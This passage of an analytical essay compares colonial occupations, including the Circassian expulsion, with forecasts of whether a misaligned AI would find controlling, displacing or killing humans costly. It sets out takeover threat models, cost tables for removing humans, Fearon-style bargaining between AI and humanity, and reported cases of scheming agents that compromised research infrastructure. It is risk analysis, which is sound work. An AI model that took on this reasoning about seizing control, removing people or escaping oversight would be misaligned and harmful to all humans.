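In the eastern Caucasus, Russia had gradually worn down a separate resistance led by the imam Shamil, who surrendered in 1859. Arreguín-Toft describes how Russian troops cut down the forests of Chechnya, which had sheltered the fighters, until they could bring heavy artillery against the mountain strongholds. In a footnote, he also lists this war among those that conciliation (such as bribes, amnesties or shared power) helped to end. Russia continued to govern most of the people it had defeated there.

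Russia dealt with the Circassians differently. In 1861 Tsar Alexander II told their representatives to move down to the plains, where Russia could control them, or leave for the Ottoman Empire. Russian troops burned villages and drove the inhabitants towards the coast, and Cossack settlers followed the army. Russia declared the war over in May 1864. Estimates of the number of people it expelled range from about 400,000 to more than a million. Many died of hunger and disease on the beaches or aboard crowded ships.

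The Circassian case differed most from Afghanistan in the occupier's best alternative to governing the population. Russia had no Circassian ruler it could trust to keep foreign powers away from the coast, and it would not leave the coast undefended. But it had settlers, a sea route and a neighbouring empire that would take the refugees. When Circassian resistance made governing the population very expensive, Russia responded by removing the population.

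| | Afghanistan | Punjab | North-west Caucasus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Very low | High | Very low |
| Strategic value to the conqueror | Disputed | High | High |
| Cost of holding | High | Moderate | Very high |
| Best alternative to governing the people | An independent-minded client ruler | A client government that had already failed | Expulsion and settlement |
| Result | Withdrawal | Annexation | Expulsion |

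Arreguín-Toft argues that barbarism can win a war but "invariably backfires" when the aim is long-term political control. French Algeria fits this claim, but the north-west Caucasus is a counterexample. After Russia expelled the Circassians, few were left to rebel, and Russia has held the region ever since. His list of wars doesn't reflect this because it ends the Russo-Circassian war in 1840, more than twenty years before the expulsion.

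His theory does help explain why the Circassians lost. Guerrillas leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach, so they depend on the enemy's restraint. In 1900 the Boer commanders were almost equally divided over whether to continue fighting Britain as guerrillas, and their faith in British civility decided them in favor of it. The British then put Boer civilians in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died.

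The reprisals in both wars had shown that Afghans could not rely on British restraint. But Britain had no practical reason to empty the country. It had no settlers waiting to move to Kabul, and it needed the Afghans as a barrier against Russia, whose army could have crossed an uninhabited country more easily.

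## Would controlling humans be costly for far more capable AI?

An AI system about as strong as a large state would probably find humans costly to control, because it would still need people or scarce machines to do most of its physical work. A far more capable system would probably avoid most of the costs that made Afghanistan not worth holding for Britain. It might also have alternatives to occupation that Britain lacked, some of which would be much worse for humans.

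The worry is about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the humans it deals with. A peer AI would roughly match a large state in planning, persuasion and force, but would depend on existing factories, power stations and workers. A superior AI would be far better than any state at all three and could design and build its own machines. Neither existed in 2026, so any claim about how one would treat people is a forecast. The evidence comes from human governments and armies that already use AI and robots.

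### Soldiers and their relief

Samuel Laing thought Britain would need 20,000 soldiers to hold Kandahar. The army would have to feed them and eventually relieve them. Local troops could also desert, as the Wali's did before Maiwand. Robots need no pay or home leave, and an AI could copy an experienced fighter's software into every new machine. They still need charging and repair, though, and an enemy can destroy them.

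By 2026, machines had taken over some of the work of soldiers in Ukraine. Russia has more men, and Livingstone reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) that machines were holding more and more of Ukraine's front line. According to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026), Ukraine contracted for 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025. In April, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said robots and drones had captured a Russian position without any infantry. In May, Ukrainian troops near Kupiansk cleared another position without sending a soldier onto the battlefield.

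Ukraine ordered more robots in six months than Laing wanted soldiers for Kandahar, but these robots could not have done the soldiers' job. Two commanders of robot units told News Anyway that humans were still essential, and one said that people had to supply the judgement. In November, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) described an attack that Russian drones defeated, though Axe thought the next 28 robots might get through. Capturing a trench is also easier than holding a town, where soldiers have to search houses and tell friends from enemies for years.

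A peer AI would therefore need human soldiers, or at least human operators and mechanics, and they could refuse to serve. A superior AI might not need them. That forecast depends on software as much as on machines, because in Ukraine machines have mainly taken over soldiers' physical tasks, while people still make the decisions.

### Transport

Moving supplies was one of the largest costs in both Afghan wars, because it took thousands of camp followers, plus thousands of troops to guard the roads.

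Robots have made the most progress in supply and evacuation. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian army's DELTA computer system recorded 7,511 of these missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. In *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, Farr (2026) estimates that they make up about 19 of every 20 robot tasks in the units that use robots most. Ukraine's defence minister has set a target for robots to do all front-line supply work.

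An AI could also send software anywhere with a network connection, whereas Britain had to march an army over the passes from India. The AI's machines would still need fuel and spare parts, and people could ambush a supply robot as easily as the Mangals ambushed British mules. But no guards would die, and the AI would lose only the robot and its load.

### Payments to local leaders

Britain paid Afghan leaders because garrisons cost far more. A peer AI would probably have the same incentive. It could pay with money it had earned or stolen, or help one human faction against another. A superior AI might be able to provide wealth or medical treatment that people valued highly at almost no cost to itself.

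The British ran into difficulty in 1841 because the chiefs stopped believing their promises. People might distrust an AI's promises for a similar reason, since it could stop paying them once it no longer needed them.

An AI might also need fewer local leaders. Britain relied on chiefs and a handful of political officers because it had few people who could speak to villagers or judge their disputes. AI systems can already translate and hold many conversations at once. If they could also run a district, which is still a forecast, an AI could deal directly with every headman, or even every household. Local leaders would have good reason to resist this, as the Afghan chiefs did when British-officered regiments threatened to replace their horsemen.

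### Information

The revolt of December 1879 surprised Roberts, who knew little about what people outside Kabul were planning. Better information would have warned him and let him punish individuals instead of making new enemies by burning villages.

The best measurements of how AI affects unrest come from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of protests and other unrest with records of police purchases of facial-recognition software. Certain weather makes unrest more likely, especially when there is already unrest elsewhere in the country, and they checked whether it had less effect where the police already had more AI. Simply comparing places with more and less of the software would have been misleading, because police buy more of it where they have had trouble.

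A one standard deviation increase in police AI (a measure of how much places typically differ from the average) reduced the effect of such weather on protests by a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments. This makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run local governments bought more technology and also had fewer protests.

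Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying the software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. The drop in hiring suggests how control could become cheaper. An MIT economist quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) expects that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" as they learn to prevent unrest before it starts.

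Resistance in China seems to have helped the state get better at controlling people. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest, and firms that won their first contracts from areas with unrest produced about 49 per cent more software products within two years. Like the Afghans who raided British convoys, Chinese protesters made the authorities spend more, but part of the money went into tools that made later protests less likely.

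The effect of AI alone is uncertain, since it meets only a loose standard of statistical significance in two of the study's four versions. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has grown. People still protest about unpaid wages and seized land, and in 2022 a movement against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship. AI may still have prevented some protests while people's grievances multiplied.

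Protesters also adapt. According to the Journal of Democracy, protesters in Hong Kong wore masks and shone lasers at cameras in 2019, though police reportedly still arrested some of them with the help of AI. In 2021, according to the same journal, Moscow's facial-recognition network reportedly helped police track and detain people who had demonstrated against Vladimir Putin.

Surveillance also costs money. Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia have each spent more than $350 million on "safe city" camera systems from China, according to a 2025 report cited by CIVICUS, an alliance of civil-society groups. Zambia has about 21 million people, so it spent at least about $16 per person. That is cheap compared with a garrison, but cameras cannot make arrests. China still relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations, a network that Carrozza and colleagues say it built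 up over decades. They think AI most helps governments that lack such a network, because these governments can now buy much of the system ready-made.

A peer AI would probably know far more about a modern city than Roberts knew about Kabul. It would know less about places with few phones and cameras. Roughly a quarter of the world's population does not use the internet. A superior AI might work out people's plans from much less evidence, but this is also a forecast.

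### Taxpayers and voters

Andrew Mack's explanation of how weak countries outlast strong ones depends on people in the strong country growing tired of the war. A superior AI might never tire. It would have no taxpayers to answer to, and no grieving families if its machines were destroyed. No election could remove it the way the 1880 election removed Lord Beaconsfield's government.

The resources needed to control humans would still matter to an AI that had no voters. Ellenborough did not answer to the Indian taxpayers who funded the first occupation, but he still ended it. An AI would have other uses for its machines and electricity. If it ruled through a human government, that government might have voters or rival factions. Several AI systems might also disagree about whether a campaign was worth the resources, but nobody knows how likely that is.

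Unlike the weaker side in the wars Mack studied, humans could strike the stronger side at home, at least at first, by attacking the data centres an AI runs on. But the AI would then be fighting for its survival, and it could not withdraw to safety the way the British withdrew to India.

| What was costly in Afghanistan | Forecast for a peer AI | Forecast for a superior AI |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and their relief | High, because it needs human soldiers or operators | Low, once it can build enough robots |
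| Transport | Lower than Britain's, but still open to attack | Low |
| Payments to local leaders | Similar to Britain's | Very low, or unnecessary |
| Poor information | Low in cities, higher elsewhere | Low almost everywhere |
| Taxpayers and voters | Only those of its human allies | None |

### Robots, chips and eight billion people

Most of the savings in the last column depend on having a very large number of machines. In 1841 about 25,000 troops tried and failed to hold Afghanistan, which had perhaps four million people (James Bryce's figure, from forty years later). That was one soldier for every 160 people. The same ratio for eight billion people would require 50 million soldiers, or machines that could do their work. Ukraine's target for 2026 was 50,000 ground robots, a thousandth of that number.

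An AI might need far fewer than 50 million. If Peter Liberman is right that modern societies are easier to coerce, it could control much of a city's population through the food and electricity supply. It might also take over robots people have already built. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, counts millions of robots already in use, including drones, self-driving cars and household machines. It warns that a software update or a hack could one day turn such machines against their owners.

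Most of these machines could not do the job of a soldier or a factory worker. Vermeer and colleagues write that many problems remain in building practical AI models for general-purpose robots, and that the market for humanoid robots is still young. They also quote an American policy group's forecast that widespread use of humanoids within a decade looks increasingly feasible.

In 2018 the analyst Mick Ryan predicted that ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026), he admits that things have changed faster than he expected, and calls the fighting in Ukraine the first generation of robotic ground combat. If robot production doubled every year from Ukraine's 2026 target, it would pass 50 million a year after ten years. This is not a prediction, since factories would run short of parts, minerals or buyers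 at some point, but today's shortage of robots is still weak evidence of a shortage in the 2040s.

AI systems also need chips and electricity. A handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, using specialised equipment from several other countries. A large data centre can use hundreds of megawatts, as much as a power station produces. An AI at war with humans would have to keep these facilities running or repair them after an attack. A peer AI would need thousands of skilled workers to do that, so humans would have something to bargain with. A superior AI might eventually replace the workers with robots, but nobody has good evidence on how long that would take.

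### RAND's study of extinction

Even if an AI could not afford to govern everyone, it might be able to kill them. In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

His team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not estimate how likely an AI was to try. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

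The team concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, but could not rule it out. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Disease and climate change were possible routes to extinction, though neither could work by accident. An AI would need four things to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
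- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed

Vermeer thinks an AI without all four would fail, but finds it plausible that developers could create one that had them, perhaps unintentionally. He notes that developers are already trying to build more autonomous systems and have observed AI capable of scheming and deception.

The study is reassuring about a peer AI. The fourth requirement is especially hard for such an AI to meet, because it would destroy the workforce that keeps it running. Dispersal also protects humans better against extinction than it protected the Afghans against occupation, because an occupying army can hold the cities and leave the hills alone, while an attacker that wants to kill everyone has to reach every survivor.

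The study is less reassuring about a superior AI. A small team can examine only the threats that people already understand, and a superior AI might find others. RAND also set extinction as its standard, which is much more than a misaligned AI would need to achieve. An AI that wanted land, or merely wanted people to stop interfering, could succeed by destroying governments and armies and leaving scattered survivors. RAND's team excluded such a collapse because it was not extinction.

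*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, argues that an AI already in control would be in no hurry and could use the people it ruled to carry out its plans. If so, it would no longer need to hide what it was doing, and it could build machines to replace human workers before it acted. But this argument assumes that the AI has already met the costs of taking and keeping control. The cost of ruling humans would therefore matter most early on, while the AI still depended on them.

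### Alternatives to governing

A misaligned AI might not want to govern anyone. Britain stayed in Kabul to keep Russia out, and would gladly have left governing to someone else. An AI might have a similarly narrow aim, such as stopping humans from attacking its data centres or building a rival system.

It could pursue that aim by ruling through paid humans. A human government might accept limits on its computers and weapons in return for money and protection, much as Abdur Rahman accepted British control of his foreign relations. This would require little from the AI, and most people might keep much of their everyday freedom. But they would depend on the ruler the AI had chosen. Abdur Rahman used British money and guns against his own subjects, and a ruler with AI surveillance would need the public's consent less than he did.

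A far more capable AI could also ignore people, as Afghan kings mostly ignored the mountains. Some people find this reassuring because humans leave most other species alone, and because greater abilities would make it easier for an AI to avoid humans or cooperate with them, as well as to destroy them. The risk could still change, since the AI's choice would depend on which option became easiest and on what it wanted. Afghan kings left the hills alone because the hills were poor and hard to tax, but an AI might want their minerals, or room for its power plants. An AI that ignored people could also kill them without meaning to, as people have destroyed many species by clearing the land those species lived on.

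An AI that wanted particular land might displace the people living there, as Russia displaced the Circassians. Like Russia, a peer AI would depend on other states to accept the people it expelled. A superior AI could build wherever it liked, but if it kept expanding, people would eventually have nowhere left to go.

Killing humans would remove any future threat from them, but also any benefit from keeping them alive. For a peer AI that benefit would be large, because people would run most of its equipment. For a superior AI it might be close to zero, unless the AI valued humans for their own sake or thought they might be useful later.

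### How resistance could backfire

Resistance makes people harder to govern, but it can also increase the losses from leaving them alone, which gives an AI more reason to remove them. Suppose that sabotage and precautions against it would take 10 units of an AI's resources a year for as long as humans survive, and that removing humans would take 500 units once. Removal would save as much as it used after 50 years, or after 25 if sabotage and precautions took twice as much each year.

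| Case | Yearly loss from resistance | One-off cost of removal | Years until removal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer AI | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| Peer AI, twice the resistance | 20 | 500 | 25 |
| Superior AI | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Superior AI, twice the resistance | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Superior AI, removal ten times as costly | 10 | 200 | 20 |

These figures leave out any benefit the AI gets from humans. If their work were worth 12 units a year, more than the 10 the AI spends on them, it would never gain by removing them. The figures also leave out the chance that removal fails. That should worry a peer AI most, because humans who survived an attempt would try to destroy it. But an AI that expected to exist for a very long time might consider even 50 years a short wait.

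Humans who sabotaged a superior AI's power supply might give it a reason to remove them that it didn't have before. The Afghans faced less of this risk because Britain had little use for an empty country. Sabotage could work well against a peer AI, which might be weak enough to lose, but people might not be able to tell which kind of AI they were fighting.

Some precautions would make humans harder to remove but no more troublesome to an AI. Vermeer, in Scientific American, recommends reducing nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that heat the climate and improving pandemic surveillance. He proposes these as ways to lower the risk of extinction from any cause, and none would require threatening an AI. They would probably help most against a peer AI, which would have to rely on weapons and factories humans had already built.

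## Could humans bargain with the costs they can impose?

Humans could probably bargain with an AI that still depended on them. The more the AI stood to lose in a war, the more it would be willing to concede to avoid one. But to get good terms, humans would also need a threat the AI believed and some way to hold it to the deal once it no longer needed them.

### Fearon's bargaining model

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one.

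Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 100, and the winner of a war would take everything. Call the AI's chance of winning p, its cost of fighting a, and the human cost of fighting h. By fighting, the AI can expect 100p − a and humans can expect 100(1 − p) − h. Neither side will accept less than that, so the human share in a peaceful deal must lie between

100(1 − p) − h and 100(1 − p) + a

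This is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. With even odds and costs of 10 for each side, humans could get anything from 40 to 60.

| Case | AI's chance of winning | Cost to the AI | Cost to humans | Possible human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even match | 50% | 10 | 10 | 40 to 60 |
| Strong AI | 95% | 1 | 5 | 0 to 6 |
| Strong AI, costly war | 95% | 20 | 5 | 0 to 25 |
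| Almost unbeatable AI | 99.9% | 0.1 | 5 | 0 to 0.2 |

Raising the strong AI's cost from 1 to 20 lifts the top of the range from 6 to 25. The bottom stays at 0, because it depends on what humans could expect from fighting. The formula does not show where in the range the two sides would settle. If they split the difference, the higher cost would raise the human share from 3 to 12.5. But if the AI could make one final offer, it would offer barely more than 0 at either cost.

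Fearon measures costs relative to what is at stake. Losing data centres worth 20 would matter a great deal to an AI in a dispute over something worth 100. If the AI expected to gain 2,000 by winning, the same loss would be only 1 per cent of the stakes, and humans could get at most 6 per cent of the total instead of 25 per cent.

Some disputes look impossible to divide, such as Fearon's example of which prince should sit on a throne. He thinks governments can usually get round this with money or by linking the dispute to other issues. In 1880, for example, Abdur Rahman got the throne and Britain got control of his foreign relations.

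### Why a war might happen anyway

Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might fight. Each may know things about its own strength or determination that the other does not, and have a reason to bluff. Or they may see a deal both would prefer to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Elphinstone had the second problem at Jagdalak in 1842, when he could not guarantee the chiefs that a British army would never come back.

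The philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AI. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), he considers AI with roughly human-level power, which is close to a peer AI.

Suppose humans and an AI are in dispute over something worth 100 to each of them. Humans have a 5 per cent chance of winning a war over it but believe they have a 50 per cent chance. If war would do 20 worth of damage to the AI and 5 to humans, humans will refuse any offer below 45, while the AI will concede no more than 25. They cannot make a deal until one of them changes its estimate.

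Goldstein gives several reasons to expect this kind of disagreement. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its odds of winning a war. Humans and AI have never fought one, and biological weapons might be useless against software. Developers do not fully understand how their systems reach decisions. People may also assume AI will always obey, and so see no reason to bargain with it.

Most of these are reasons for both sides to be uncertain rather than to disagree, and two equally uncertain sides could still settle. Fearon points out that fully rational sides with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so sharing evidence should help. An AI could demonstrate its strength, for example, but that might do serious damage or show humans how to defend themselves.

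Goldstein's second cause of war is a power shift, in which one side grows stronger and so gains a reason to break today's bargain later. Suppose humans and an AI are evenly matched this year, and a war would cost each side 10. Next year, the AI would have a 95 per cent chance of winning, at a cost to itself of 1. Each year there are resources worth 100, and whoever wins a war this year keeps them in both years.

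If humans fight now, they can expect 90, which is half of 200, minus their costs of 10. If they make peace, they can expect at most 6 next year, so they will want at least 84 this year, which the AI could give them. But if ten such years follow instead of one, fighting now is worth 540, while peace is worth at most 160, even if the AI gives humans everything this year. The AI therefore cannot offer enough this year to make up for what it will be able to take later.

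Goldstein expects AI to gain power quickly because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly improve itself. He also notes that some bargains would shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would humans who let an AI improve itself.

His third cause, a lack of shared limits, would make a war harder to contain. Human enemies sometimes spare cities or avoid poison gas, partly because each side can retaliate in kind. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be in human cities. In 1842 the British held Dost Mohammad while his son held British prisoners, so each side had something the other wanted back, but humans might have no such hostages in a war with an AI.

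Goldstein illustrates the problem with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back makes sense only if a side thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Without familiar limits, neither side has much reason to expect the other to hold back.

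Goldstein does not apply any of this to AI that is vastly stronger than humans. He thinks we can learn nothing from bargaining models about people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less and less from conflict as the gap in power grows. Fearon's formula still gives an answer in that case, as the last row of the table shows. Both sides would prefer a deal to a war, but the deal would leave humans with almost nothing.

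### Barnett's case for a settlement

Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, thinks misaligned AI systems would probably trade or compromise with humans rather than fight them. He argues that economists already assume people, firms and countries have conflicting goals, yet their models do not predict constant war. War is usually more wasteful than trade, he says, whatever the two sides value. He adds that most people expect genetically engineered humans to trade with everyone else, even if they become far more intelligent, and asks why AI should be different.

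Barnett is right that conflicting goals alone do not explain a war. Wei Dai replied in an online debate with him that a settlement also needs accurate beliefs about who would win and promises that both sides can trust. An AI might keep the peace for now and take people's property later, by fraud, blackmail or force. Barnett answered that humans are already irrational and mostly live in peace, so making one side more rational should not make war more likely. That is a reasonable answer about misjudgement, but it does not solve the problem of power shifts.

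Another critic accepts that an AI would bargain but asks how much humans would get. If the AI were almost certain to win, it would concede no more than what it would lose by removing humans. Barnett has suggested that people could still be well off with a very small share of a much richer world's resources.

That might eventually be true, but people would need a lot of land at first. At Bangladesh's population density, all eight billion people would occupy about 6 million square kilometres, or 4 per cent of the world's land, and farms currently take up about a third. Barnett also told this critic that, if AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century, he sees about a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction.

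Fearon's argument therefore gives more reason to expect peace than a good life for humans under it. A deal that left humans with 1 per cent of what they have now would still count as peaceful in his model.

### What could people withhold?

The most obvious thing humans could withhold is their work. The faster a peer AI could replace the workers, the less it would lose if they stopped.

Suppose an AI and humans dispute something worth 100, and the AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war over it. Suppose also that human work is worth 20 a year to the AI, and that the AI's only loss from fighting itself would be this work. If the AI needs a year to replace the workers, it would lose 20 by fighting, and humans could get up to 25 of the 100 by bargaining. If it needs only two and a half weeks, it would lose about 1, and they could get no more than 6.

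Cutting off electricity would work faster than a strike, but hospitals and water pumps often use the same grid as data centres. Separate switches for data centres would reduce the harm to people, but would be less useful against an AI that had its own generators.

Humans could also withhold legal standing. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems own property and make contracts, because they would then have more to gain from trading with people. If an AI broke a contract, courts could freeze its accounts. But an AI that could buy factories and hire builders might stop needing people sooner, and once it did, humans might not be able to take its rights away.

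Some AI safety researchers want to offer deals much earlier. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposals to give a scheming AI model money or computing power if it works honestly or turns itself in. The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks such a model might prefer a deal to attempting a takeover. A deal seems most likely to work with a weak AI, because its takeover attempt would probably fail.

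### How much does AI research still need people?

AI companies have started to measure how much of their own research AI can do. Anthropic uses a scale from 0, where people do everything, to 5, where AI works entirely alone. At level 4, its Claude models complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached level 4 for 26 per cent of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

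OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When its AI agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they had needed human intervention more than half the time. But the agents' total running time, which was less than people's total working hours until June, was about three times those hours by mid-August. This does not mean the agents did three times as much useful research.

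OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

All these figures come from the companies themselves. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude analyzed how Anthropic's staff did them, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. OpenAI calls its own measurements preliminary.

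*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases like these. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own employees have, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

If the figures are roughly right, AI research still needed people in the summer of 2026, but needed them less each month. Physical work may take longer to automate, so an AI that could do all of OpenAI's research might still need people to repair the power lines.

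People at OpenAI have also withheld resources from AI. On 20 July 2026, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it placed extra restrictions on its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. People still controlled the computers, but they gave more computing power to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction. A refusal that covers one model or one company may therefore slow AI development much less than it seems to.

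### Losing leverage before a fight

People could lose their leverage through a long series of ordinary decisions, without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and officials have less reason to care what people want.

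A power company might automate its repairs to save money. That would also reduce what an AI would lose if the repair workers went on strike. No single company would have much reason to consider this, because its decision alone would make little difference.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. Mass unemployment might cause a political backlash that stopped automation. This objection makes gradual disempowerment less certain, but people would have to react before they lost most of their influence, while governments still needed them as voters and workers.

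The Afghans had more time. They let the British take Kabul in 1839 and again in 1879, then made each occupation expensive. The British needed local food and open roads for as long as they stayed, so the Afghans could keep putting pressure on them.

The chiefs of 1841 are a closer parallel. They rebelled while the British still relied on them to keep the roads open, before the new British-officered regiments could replace the chiefs' horsemen.

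Humans might likewise have to act while AI still depended on them. That would mean giving up some of its benefits when many people saw no danger. They would also need to gain something they would keep even if the AI broke its promises.

Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI abilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. These limits would prolong AI's dependence on people, so humans would not have to rely on its promises as soon. But companies and governments would have to enforce the limits against competitors who could gain by cheating.

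### Would the threat be credible?

Suppose humans and a strong AI are in dispute over something worth 100, and humans would have a 5 per cent chance of winning it in a war. War would cost the AI 20 and humans 5. The AI would therefore concede up to 25 to avoid fighting, but it offers only 3. Humans' expected gain from fighting is zero, so they would do better to accept the 3. If the AI understands this, it can ignore their threat to fight for more.

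Humans could try to make the threat automatic, for instance by building a system that would destroy data centres unless officials regularly stopped it. But the system might go off by accident, and a capable AI might disable it before making any demands.

Threatening to impose costs could also provoke the war it was meant to prevent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down, while the AI either cooperates or fights. Mutual trust and mutual attack can both be stable. But if the AI expects an attack, it has more reason to fight, and once it would gain by fighting, conflict is the only stable outcome. The game is too simple to show how likely this is, but it suggests that humans should have a way to convince an AI that they will leave it alone if it cooperates.

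People can threaten to refuse work more believably than they can threaten war, because they would lose less by it and could end it at any time. But it would be difficult to get enough people to join in. An AI might need only a few thousand skilled workers and could pay them extremely well. Even if only one person in a thousand were willing to work for it, that would be eight million people. In 1842 the British helped to free their prisoners by bribing the commander of the guard, although most of the country opposed the British.

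Afghan resistance needed less coordination, because many attackers gained something from it. The Mangals who raided a British convoy in 1879 took mules, so British officers had good reason to expect more raids even if nobody threatened them. People who attacked a data centre would probably gain much less and might lose services they relied on. Some would do it anyway, out of anger or principle. The crowd that killed Burnes had refused large sums of money, and the AI might have to allow for such people.

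An AI's promises could be just as hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with very powerful AI could convince other countries that it would not overrun them. The country could train its AI to follow written rules about respecting other countries' sovereignty. But training does not always produce the behaviour developers want, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to outsiders how an AI will behave. Humans bargaining with an AI would need this kind of proof to trust its promises.

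### Would rival AI systems help?

Humans might do better if several AI systems competed for their support. Abdur Rahman benefited from a similar rivalry, because Britain paid and armed him partly to keep Russia out. Suppose two evenly matched AI systems are in dispute over something worth 100 to each of them. If human support would raise either side's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, it would be worth up to 10 to that side, but it would be worth only 1 if it changed the odds by a single percentage point.

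Goldstein favours building AI systems with very different designs, since they might find it harder to cooperate against humans. But rival systems might still be better at making deals with each other than with people. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), suggests that advanced AIs could make binding commitments that humans cannot, and could show each other the procedures they would follow. In one example, an AI demands everything if it can prove that the other will give in. Otherwise it insists on at least half, and fights if they cannot agree.

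People cannot prove their intentions in this way, so two AI systems might trust each other more than they trust humans. They could then divide the world's resources between themselves. Britain and Russia had each spent decades trying to keep the other out of Afghanistan, but in 1907 they reached an agreement about the country without consulting its ruler, Habibullah.

DiGiovanni allows that AI systems might fail to reach an agreement. They might commit themselves to incompatible demands and then fight. Humans could gain from such a war if both sides needed their help, but it could also destroy the power stations and farms that people depend on.
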